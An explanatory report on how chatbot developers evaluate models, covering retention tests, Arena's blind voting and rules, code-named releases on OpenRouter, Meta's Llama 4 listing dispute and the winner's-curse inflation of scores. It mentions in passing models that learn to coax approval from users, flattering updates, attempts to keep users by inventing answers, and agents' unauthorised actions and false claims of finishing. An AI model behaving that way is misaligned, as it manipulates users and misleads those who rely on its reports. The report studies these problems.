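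Choosing the survey questions is harder than finding people to answer them, because well-being changes slowly and a chatbot is a small part of most people's lives. Using the survey as a reward signal would also be risky. A model trained to get cheerful answers might learn to coax them out of people, much as Williams and Carroll's models learned to coax out a thumbs-up. Well-being is probably safer as a guardrail metric, so that a rise doesn't count in a candidate model's favour.

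#### Asking someone other than the user

Cheng and colleagues' measure compares how often a model endorses an action with how often other people do. It doesn't use users' reactions, so a developer can run it before anyone has used the candidate. The researchers suggest that regulators require such audits before deployment, arguing that competition alone won't fix behaviour that users reward. The results depend on whose judgement serves as the standard. The standard used here mostly reflects American norms, which would fit badly in countries where people expect different advice on family disputes.

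#### Testing for attempts to keep the user

A developer can also test for behaviour that serves only to retain users. It might give the candidate model a question with a complete answer and check whether the model lets the conversation end there. It might ask something the model can't answer, to see whether the model admits this or makes up an answer to keep the user from trying a rival. It might also describe a need that a competitor's free tool would meet, or have a simulated user mention cancelling plans with friends to keep chatting. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark of manipulative patterns in chatbots, includes a category for user retention, though it covers only some of these situations.

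These tests take fewer resources than a month-long trial and can find a fault before launch. Their main difficulty is that the same behaviour can be helpful or manipulative. For example, proposing a next step helps someone who is planning a trip and has forgotten the visa. Graders would need to judge whether the proposal served the user's purpose, and the audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests they would often disagree.

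The retention tests would be most useful alongside an A/B test. If a candidate brings more people back but scores worse on them, the developer should suspect that it won by holding on to people. If return visits rise and scores on the retention tests stay level, greater usefulness is the more likely explanation, at least among users who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

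## Why do developers test unnamed models on public sites?

An A/B test can't show how a candidate would do against a rival's model, and a company with few users can hardly run one. Public testing sites help with both problems. On some, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On others, programmers can use an unreleased model for free under a code name, and its developer usually identifies itself later.

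### How an Arena vote works

The best-known voting site is Arena, which has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Two doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023, and it became a company in 2025. According to *LMArena* (Zhang, 2026), a visitor types a prompt, anything from a casual question to a technical task, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Arena ignores votes cast after the names appear.

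Before computing a ranking, Arena also discards conversations in which a model revealed its identity and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted the votes from those battles. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder, with more coding, and this change in the mix can shift a model's score a little.

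### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would be a poor way to rank models, because it depends on which opponents they met. Arena uses a version of a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a score $s$, its *Arena Score*, and the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_j - s_i)/400}}$$

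Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or 64%, and a lead of 200 points means 76%.

Suppose one established model has a score of 1,500 and another has 1,300. If candidate X has faced only the stronger model and won 36% of its battles, and candidate Y has faced only the weaker one and won 64%, both candidates score 1,400. Their win rates put X 100 points below its opponent and Y 100 points above its own. In practice, each model faces many opponents, and Arena looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes together. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 50 points to every score would change none of them.

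A model's score is an estimate that becomes more precise with more votes. If a model wins about half its battles, the standard error of its win rate after 1,000 votes is $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. Near an even win rate, one percentage point is worth about 7 Arena points, so the score's 95% confidence interval is about 22 points either way. When researchers entered the same model twice, it scored 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena attributed the gap to ordinary noise in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

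Two candidates built on the same base model may differ by much less than 22 points. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap takes about 19,000 votes per candidate, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. A developer who compares several variants at 1,000 votes each is therefore choosing partly by luck, an effect measured in a later section.

### Arena's rules for unreleased models

LMSYS (2024), the research group that first ran the site, published a policy in March 2024, and Arena has revised it several times. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 30 April version, defines an unreleased model as one that the public can neither download nor use through an API or a service. Arena enters these models in battles under anonymous labels. It tests each model until the score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then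 gives the developer the results privately and removes the model from the site. Any developer may test several variants, as far as Arena's capacity allows.

Arena has stricter rules for released models than for unreleased ones. Once it starts testing a released model, it will not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. A developer can therefore withhold a bad result for an unreleased candidate, but not for a released model.

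When a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Arena introduced this tag in September 2025. It first proposed requiring 2,000 fresh votes, and only when more than 10 models had been in testing at once. The adopted rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough.

A developer can also get a public score before general release. To do so, it must:

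- offer the model in Arena's own chat and keep it accessible for at least 30 days;
- announce publicly that general access will follow within two weeks of the score;
- confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release.

If the released model differs from the one it tested, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can test the model again. Such a promise was clearly needed by April 2025, when Arena complained that Meta should have made clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), a case the next section covers. The promise applies only to early listings. When Arena tests a model anonymously and lists it after an ordinary release, it relies on new votes as the safeguard, because they measure the version the company released.

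An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is probably newer, because it covers an agent mode whose leaderboard opened in June 2026. It keeps the same steps for anonymous tests but requires listed models to be available worldwide. It also omits a sentence that had let developers choose the system prompt for a released model under test. This change is useful because a system prompt can greatly alter a model's manner.

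Under both versions, every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models. Up to 80% of battles could therefore include an unreleased model, although the true share may be much lower.

### Free models under code names

OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through a single interface, including "stealth" models whose makers stay anonymous for a while. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes the launch of one after OpenAI offered OpenRouter an unreleased model for a two-week trial. The engineers had a day to disguise it. Error messages, message numbering and the way a model splits text into tokens can all reveal which company runs it.

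Many code names now have a confirmed owner:

| Code name | Where and when | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| nano-banana | Arena, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
| Polaris Alpha | OpenRouter, November 2025 | An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 |
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter, February 2026 | An early version of Z.ai's GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter, March 2026 | An early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |
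| Elephant Alpha | OpenRouter, April 2026 | Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant Group's Inclusion AI |
| HappyHorse | Artificial Analysis, April 2026 | A video model from Alibaba |
| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter, August 2026 | A Z.ai model |

OpenRouter identifies Polaris Alpha on its listing and links to the official GPT-5.1. It has added similar notes to the pages for Pony, Hunter and Elephant Alpha, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). Unlike the other models in the table, HappyHorse appeared on a site for comparing video models, where it reached first place before Alibaba claimed it.

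A trial on OpenRouter is less blind than an Arena battle. Programmers know the model's code name, choose to use it for free, and don't see its answers next to a rival's. Hunter Alpha had processed more than 160 billion tokens by mid-March 2026, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). That shows demand for a capable free model, but not whether people would have picked Hunter Alpha over a rival at the same price.

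Users also try to guess the maker. NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral* reported that when a user asked Hunter Alpha who had created it, the model replied that it knew only its name, its size and how much text it could handle. Some users wrongly concluded that it came from DeepSeek. Ox Alpha's maker stayed hidden for about six days. SiliconANGLE described a test that matched the model with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of nine technical fingerprints, though the tester warned that these could prove only shared infrastructure. A deliberately faulty request then produced an error message that pointed to Z.ai, according to *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that the model was its own.

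### Who receives the prompts

People who visit Arena may not know that their conversations can go to model developers. Under its current policy, Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with the models' developers, after using software to remove personal and sensitive details. An earlier version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, limited the sample that came with private results to 20% of the votes, and let developers request data containing their own models' answers. The current version sets no percentage.

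On OpenRouter, prompts to an unnamed model go directly to a company whose name the user does not know. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* lets the company collect what users type to train and improve the model, and requires each listing to indicate whether the company intends to train on that material. The notices for Polaris Alpha and Hunter Alpha told users that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model.

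Ox Alpha's terms were less clear. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* reported that the model's OpenRouter listing told users the provider kept their prompts but did not train on them. Politis found that OpenRouter's general terms allowed broader use, while OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, told users that nobody kept the data. On its *Ox Alpha* page, OpenRouter described its role as routing requests to a third party. A programmer who sent an employer's private code to Ox Alpha that week could not have known which company held it or how long it would be kept.

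Users of a code-named model don't know which company made it, but the company still sees what they type. That may be a fair exchange for someone playing with a free chatbot, but not for someone working on confidential files, and companies designed several of these models for that kind of work.

### What developers gain

Arena gives developers votes from people who don't know whose model they are judging. A company can use those votes to choose among its candidates, and Zhang writes that laboratories may have dozens of internal options. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* reports more than 300 pre-release tests. Arena sells testing, so its customers include companies that it ranks. Sacra argues that favouring them would damage the credibility they are paying for, which gives Arena a good commercial reason to be fair but doesn't guarantee that it is.

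Code-named releases yield less organized information, but they let people use a model for longer tasks. Programmers connected Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha to coding agents, for example. A vote between two short answers would never reveal a fault in the twentieth step of a task. OpenRouter described Polaris Alpha as a model provided to gather feedback from the community.

Anonymity also limits the damage to a company's reputation if the model is bad. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* suggests that anonymity gives companies more freedom to experiment. A company could quietly drop a model that users disliked, so a list of confirmed code names probably overstates how often these trials go well.

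If an unnamed model is good, its anonymity attracts publicity. 极客公园 argues that foreign programmers have heard of many Chinese companies but never tried their models, and that a mysterious code name with free access attracts more clicks than an unfamiliar brand. Google's experience with nano-banana suggests that this works for famous companies too. The model drew so many people to Arena that some asked for pictures in parts of the site that could not make them, and Arena had to filter out those prompts. Google has kept the nickname for the model's successors, including one listed as Nano Banana 2.1 in October 2026.

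#### How much are the prompts worth?

Arena's prompts may be more valuable to a developer than the score. Zhang reports that about 75% of each day's prompts were new as of December 2024. The prompts therefore show what users currently ask, including questions missing from the developer's own test set.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025 to see how the data was shared among developers. Battles involving Google's and OpenAI's models supplied an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, compared with 29.7% for all 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that tests many variants at once collects more data because Arena can send prompts to each of them. A company that runs its model on its own servers also sees the prompts as they arrive.

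Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals. They disclosed their stake in the result. Arena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when its own statistics gave 40.9%. The gap comes mostly from different definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones. Together they come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

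The two sides also disagreed about who had been allowed to test several variants. Singh and colleagues described an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had launched private variants partly to conduct the study, and had tested none privately before then. Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test multiple variants. Although the existing rules were public, a small company could easily have read them without realising that it could test many variants at once.

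To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They considered this a conservative estimate, since some companies have access to far more private data. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts and that its judge is a language model, so the experiment did not measure how human visitors would vote.

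The objection is valid but limited. Against the same opponent, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a gain of that size from human voters. But it suggests that a model can learn the kinds of question people ask on Arena and the kinds of answer that do well there. Arena also seems to accept automatic scoring as a partial substitute for human votes, since it now publishes automatic ratings, calibrated in advance, for new models while human votes accumulate (Arena, 2026).

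The experiment doesn't show whether such a gain is good for users. Training on Arena's prompts may make a better assistant if they resemble the questions people ask elsewhere. Otherwise, the model has mostly learned to give answers that Arena's visitors prefer.

### Which answers win votes

Voters' preferences can depend on things unrelated to the quality of an answer. When Arena began turning ordinary chats into battles, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. People may prefer an answer in the style they have grown used to, or a company's models may handle each other's text better.

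Arena corrects for such effects by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_i - s_j + b)/400}}$$

where $b$ is the advantage, in points, that model $i$ gets from the bias. Arena estimates $b$ from the votes along with the scores. It adjusts for response style, such as an answer's length and formatting, in much the same way. Suppose that a model beats its rival in 60% of battles, which implies a lead of 70 points, and that its longer answers are worth 30 of them. After the adjustment it leads by 40 points, so it would win about 56% of battles between answers of similar style.

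How well the correction works depends on which features it adjusts for. A longer answer may cover something its rival left out, and adjusting for length then removes some of the credit for being thorough. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects in its search arena than in ordinary chat, so it ranked search models without a style adjustment while it studied the difference. A developer who learned from chat battles that a certain format wins could therefore be wrong about how people want search results presented.

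Adjusting for length and formatting also does not correct for flattery, which Arena's voters may well favour, as people did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of late March 2025 ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5, and Willison cited that rank as a reason to take the update seriously. The update was very probably GG, the flattering version that OpenAI restored a month later. GG's better coding and instruction-following may have earned the votes, but its flattery did not prevent the high ranking.

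Votes are also a weak measure of accuracy, because visitors often don't know the answers to the questions they ask. In 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that ranks models on factual accuracy as well as human preference, which suggests that votes alone don't reward accuracy enough. Easy questions also make it harder to tell good models apart, because both models may be right and voters then choose between them on style. Arena classes about a third of its prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level, and it finds sharper differences between models on the expert-level prompts.

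Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents on a separate leaderboard using what people do during a task, such as whether they download the finished file, correct the model or show disapproval. In October it added an *Alignment Index*, which tracks unauthorised actions and false claims of having finished, both of which a voter who sees only the final answer would usually miss.

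## What did Meta test on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4?

Meta released Llama 4, part of its Llama family of open-weight models, on the first weekend of April 2025. The release consisted of two models, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. Maverick quickly took second place on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. It then emerged that the second-placed model was not the one people could download, and that Meta had tested dozens of unnamed variants on the site before the launch. Some critics also accused Meta of training on test questions. The evidence for these charges varies a good deal, so each should be judged separately.

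### How researchers identified the unnamed models

Arena appears to remove battles with unreleased models from the data it publishes, so Singh and colleagues collected their own. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that opened about 150 battles a day, for a total of 5,864. The script asked both models who they were, sometimes telling them to give only a name and a maker, then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. After the vote, Arena displayed the models' code names, and the script stored each one with the model's answer. Arena should have discarded the votes because the models had identified themselves.

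The researchers also ran about 500 battles on Arena's vision leaderboard, which covers questions about images. When a code-named model's answers consistently identified a company as its maker, they attributed the model to that company.

| Developer | Unnamed variants on the main board | Further variants on the vision board |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
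| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta in open-weight models. The four Cohere variants on the main board were their own. The start-up Reka had one variant, and academic labs had none.

### How reliable is the count?

A model can misidentify its maker. In the study, several experimental models answered as if they came from OpenAI or Google, but the researchers traced them to a project run by Arena's own team. Such mistakes are especially likely with Meta, because anyone can download a Llama model and train it further, and the resulting model may still give its name as Llama.

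Some of the attributions also rest on very little evidence. Seven of Meta's 27 variants, named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave 18 identifying answers in total, and two of them gave only one each. Most of the other attributions have much stronger support. For example, a variant called kronus named Meta 73 times. Excluding every model with fewer than five identifying answers would leave Meta with 20 variants on the main board and Google with 9, so Meta's lead doesn't depend on the weak cases.

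The count could also be too low. The researchers found 14 other anonymous models whose developers they could not identify. One was called anonymous-engine-1, and an apparently related model, anonymous-engine-2, identified itself as Llama. The researchers' table also lists six Cohere variants, while LMArena counted nine. LMArena's count covers about a month more, which may explain the difference, but the researchers' script could also have missed some. LMArena disputed several of the paper's other figures but not the count of 27.

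Arena's users had noticed some of this testing. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter linked to a Reddit thread about possible Llama 4 prototypes on Arena and guessed that Meta had entered at least seven.

The three months of scraping ended just before Meta launched Llama 4, and companies have the most candidates to compare just before a launch. A scrape at another time might have found a different company testing the most candidates, and the researchers warn that they may have undercounted candidates from companies with fewer launches in that period.

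### Was it wrong to test so many variants?

Arena's blind votes are a reasonable way for Meta to choose among its candidates. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing, but they object that a company could see all of its scores and publish only one. They recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of unreleased variants, and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time.

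LMArena replied that every developer could do the same, that large laboratories submit more variants because they build more models, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That reasoning is fair when the goal is to choose a model. But readers also use published scores to compare a model with its rivals, and for that purpose the best of 27 results is not equivalent to a single result (the next section covers the size of the difference).

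Private testing also disadvantages other developers. When Cohere increased its variants from one to three, the share of test prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company with 27 variants on the site was taking up a good deal of the volunteers' time.

The scraped battles do not show any variant's score or which variant Meta chose. The 27 variants may not have been competing for the same release, because Meta had announced only part of the Llama 4 family by April and some could have been candidates for other model sizes. Meta almost certainly tested about 27 variants and published one score, but the claim that it published the best of the 27 is an inference. Publishing only one score broke no Arena rule, and the more serious criticism is of the rules, which let companies keep the other scores private.

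The style of one variant, code-named spider, hints at what Meta was testing. Most of Meta's variants answered the identity question in a few words, but spider praised the question as refreshingly direct, promised "No fluff", and went on for about a hundred words. Its style closely resembles that of the Maverick entry that reached second place a few weeks later, though nobody outside Meta has confirmed a connection.

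### The Maverick entry that nobody could download

Meta claimed that Maverick could beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Its announcement, as Mowshowitz's reader quoted it, also promised a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and supported this with an Arena score of 1417, which it attributed in the same sentence to "an experimental chat version".

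The wording was accurate but easy to misread. A customer comparing cost and performance would naturally have paired the price of the model on sale with the score of a different model. The leaderboard listed the entry as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* accepts that this label was correct and that Arena did not expressly forbid customised versions, but points out that readers had no indication that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

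People who tried the downloadable Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the one on Arena, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Arena then published more than 2,000 battles involving its version of Maverick, with the prompts, answers and votes. That version, which had been tuned, wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers than its opponents and often used emoticons. Gizmodo's *Meta cheated on AI benchmarks* quotes Arena's statement that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena promised to revise its rules, and companies that want an early public score must now confirm that they will release the same model they list.

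Arena also tested the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. By the end of the month it was 35th, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that it ranked below older models, including GPT-4o.

#### How much did the tuning change?

Arena's adjustment for length and formatting moved the tuned Maverick only from second place to fifth, but replacing the tuned version with the released one moved Maverick down thirty places. The tuning must therefore have changed something that the adjustment doesn't cover, and a chattier, warmer tone is an obvious candidate. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because the scores of neighbouring models were often only marginally apart, according to The Decoder.

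32nd place was not a fair summary of the released model either. At its release, it ranked 15th of 101 models on the index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines many benchmarks. It scored 49 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, just behind GPT-4o at 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Arena's voters also ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet low, below the older Qwen 2.5.

Maverick's worst weakness was in following long texts, and customers could not have learned this from either its high Arena rank or its low one. Fiction.live tests whether a model can follow a long story, including who knows what and when. With texts of 120,000 tokens, the released Maverick was right 28.1% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Meta had advertised that Maverick could take in a million tokens. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, perhaps 3,000 tokens, so its voters could not have tested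 the model on texts this long.

#### What Meta's leaders said

According to Heise, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all sorts of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Heise found this evasive, with some justification, because the question was why Meta had advertised one version's score but released another.

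Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was more candid when Patel interviewed him later that month. In the passage quoted by Willison (2025), he said it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning. He concluded that many benchmarks are easy to game and that Meta would rely mainly on what users of its products report and do. As an example, he cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered a great model even though it was nowhere near the top.

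He may be right about Arena, but Meta had put the Arena score in its launch announcement three weeks earlier. His remark is also evidence about leaderboards generally. If one team could easily lift a model that far by tuning it for voters, other companies could presumably do the same. Some of them might release the tuned version, in which case their entries would be honest but tuning would still raise their rank.

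Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account in a Financial Times interview published in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

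LeCun was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was leaving to start a rival company, was on poor terms with the new leadership, and regards language models as a dead end. But his claim that the team used different models for different benchmarks matches what Meta had disclosed about the Arena score. If the team did the same with other benchmarks, that would be new and more serious, but The Decoder's summary doesn't name any.

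His description of Zuckerberg's anger doesn't quite match the relaxed tone of the April interview. But Zuckerberg might well have defended his staff in public while losing faith in them in private, and Llama 4's poor reception gave him other reasons to doubt them.

Of the three charges, only the mismatched listing holds up. Meta labeled the model "experimental," so the listing wasn't an outright lie. But a leaderboard is meant to help people choose among models they can use, and Meta used it to advertise a model that wasn't publicly available. Arena shares some of the blame because it accepted the entry under rules that didn't clearly prohibit it.

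### Did Meta train Llama 4 on test questions?

An anonymous post accused Meta of cheating on Llama 4's benchmarks. The writer claimed to have worked on the model and said they had resigned and asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. They also said they had heard that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. The post spread quickly on X and Reddit, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that the claim was "simply not true" and that Meta "would never do that".

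Training on test questions would be worse than the mismatched listing, because the model would score above its real ability with no label to show it. Many people found the rumour believable because the model they downloaded was weaker than its published results suggested.

That disappointment has more ordinary explanations, though. Some of those testers were comparing the downloadable Maverick with the tuned one on Arena. Al-Dahle also blamed faulty set-ups, saying that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and outside services would need several days to get them running properly. Small technical details can matter that much. Artificial Analysis had been marking some multiple-choice answers wrong because of how the models phrased them. Once it accepted the phrase "The best answer is A", Scout's index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. But faulty set-ups don't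 explain everything, because the released Maverick still ranked in the thirties on Arena weeks later.

The good results from independent testers don't rule out that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions either. Many of the tests are public, so a model trained on the questions would do well no matter who ran them. Better evidence would come from questions written after Llama 4's training ended, or from the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

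LeCun's later remarks don't support the accusation, because a developer can misreport results by using a different model for each benchmark without training any of the models on the questions.

Training on Arena's own prompts is a less clear-cut case, and Al-Dahle's denial, which concerned test sets, doesn't settle it. A company that hosts its own variants can see the prompts visitors send them. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts their models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so training on one month's prompts would give a model some practice on the next month's test. Nobody has shown that Meta did this.

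An unnamed source accused Meta of training on test questions, and the executive who denied it had an interest in doing so. Without better evidence, the accusation remains unproven.

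## How much does choosing the best of many variants inflate its score?

An Arena score comes from a limited number of votes, so it is partly luck. If a developer tests one model, its score is as likely to be too high as too low, but if the developer tests 27 and keeps the highest scorer, that model's score will usually be too high, even if the model is good. Statisticians call this tendency for a winner's score to exceed its true value the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

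### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a developer enters the same model on Arena several times under different code names. Each copy's score is the true score plus a chance error, whose typical size is the standard error $\sigma$. The higher of two copies will exceed the true score by $0.56\sigma$ on average. With $N$ copies the average excess is $e(N)\,\sigma$, where $e(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The largest draw falls below $x$ only if every draw does, which happens with probability $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single draw falls below $x$. So

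$$e(N) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; d\!\left[\Phi(x)^N\right]$$

This number grows slowly. It is 1.54 for ten copies and 2.25 for fifty.

Real variants are not identical. If their true scores spread around an average with standard deviation $\tau$, the measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, because independent variances add. The best measured score therefore leads the average variant by

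$$e(N)\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Some of that lead is real. A variant that measures 30 points above average may be very good, or it may be ordinary and very lucky. On average, the real share of its lead is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

and the rest is error. When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are equal, half of the winner's lead disappears on retesting.

On Arena, a model's standard error is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes. The table uses 11 points, the standard error after 1,000 votes. Its last two columns assume $\tau = 15$, an illustrative value. With that value, two variants picked at random would differ by about 17 points, and the better one would win 52% of their battles.

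| Variants tested | $e(N)$ | False lead, identical variants | Real lead, $\tau = 15$ | False lead, $\tau = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 19 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 24 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 27 | 15 |

Researchers attributed 27 variants to Meta. If a developer had 27 identical variants, the best one would lead by about 22 points through luck alone. If the variants differed, the best one would lead by about 37 points, of which 24 would reflect real differences and 13 would be luck. Luck adds less in this case because it is less likely to decide the winner when some variants really are better.

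Votes cast after the choice don't systematically favour the winner. If 2,000 of them are added to the original 1,000, the original votes make up a third of the total, so the false lead shrinks to a third of its size, from 22 points to about 7 for identical variants.

The size of the curse also depends on which variant's true quality the top score is compared with. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates two gaps. A customer wants to know how far the chosen variant's score exceeds that variant's own true quality, which is the 13 points above. A developer may want to know how far the top score exceeds the quality of the truly best variant. With 27 variants and $\tau = 15$, the truly best variant leads the average by 30 points, so the top score of 37 is 7 points too high. On these figures, the developer will on average release a variant about 6 points worse than its best one, because noise sometimes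 gives a worse variant the top score.

### Entering the same model twice

The identical models mentioned earlier were copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that answers questions about images. Singh and colleagues entered them in March 2025 without telling Arena that they were the same. They reported scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They used only two copies to take up less of the voters' time.

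LMArena, which gives the lower score as 1,054, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that there was no evidence the rankings would have differed. Arena's ranking takes the intervals into account, so two models with close scores can share a rank.

The paper's intervals, about 21 points either way, are what roughly 1,000 votes would give. At that count, two copies of one model would differ by 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time, so LMArena was right to call the gap noise. But a developer who can test two copies and drop the lower score still gains about 6 points on average from that noise. Companies also quote scores in their launch announcements, as Meta did for Maverick, usually without the interval.

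The second test used two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B. Both had done well enough in Cohere's internal tests to be finalists, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. At that level of precision, two equally good variants would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so these two probably did differ in quality. With $\tau = 15$, the best guess is that the true gap was about 23 points. But the paper describes the two scores as "extreme ends". If the researchers picked this pair from a larger set, the winner's curse applies to their experiment too.

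### The argument over the simulation

A test of two variants doesn't show how much a company gains from testing 20 or 50. To estimate this, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score as the family grew. Their figures for the gain vary. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* quotes the original claim as 100 points from 20 variants. A later version of the paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. The smaller gain is probably the intended one, since the appendix repeats it. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 gives no simulated gain, and neither do the conference slides, though the slides still include the live tests.

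LMArena objected in a note that the simulation merely drew numbers from a bell curve and reported the largest, so the result depended entirely on the variance the researchers had chosen. The later version generates battles and fits Arena's own Bradley–Terry formula to them. That answers part of the objection, but the spread among variants is still an assumption.

LMArena ran its own simulation of identical variants, starting from real Arena data. The gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades to zero as new votes arrive. The formula above gives about 14. Ties may explain the difference, because a tie adds less random variation than a win or a loss. If a third of votes were ties, the formula would give about 12.

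So the two sides barely disagree about identical variants. The paper's appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, a common approximation to $e(N)$ that is about a quarter too high at $N = 50$.

LMArena's choice of 3,000 votes favoured its case, though. In its note, it treated 3,000 votes as the minimum for a model on Arena, but it wrote in its public reply that it used to list models after 2,000. The formula gives a false lead of 17 points at 2,000 votes, and 25 points at the 1,000 or so suggested by the Aya intervals. Both are far below 100, but they are enough to move a model past several others with similar scores in the weeks when a launch gets the most attention.

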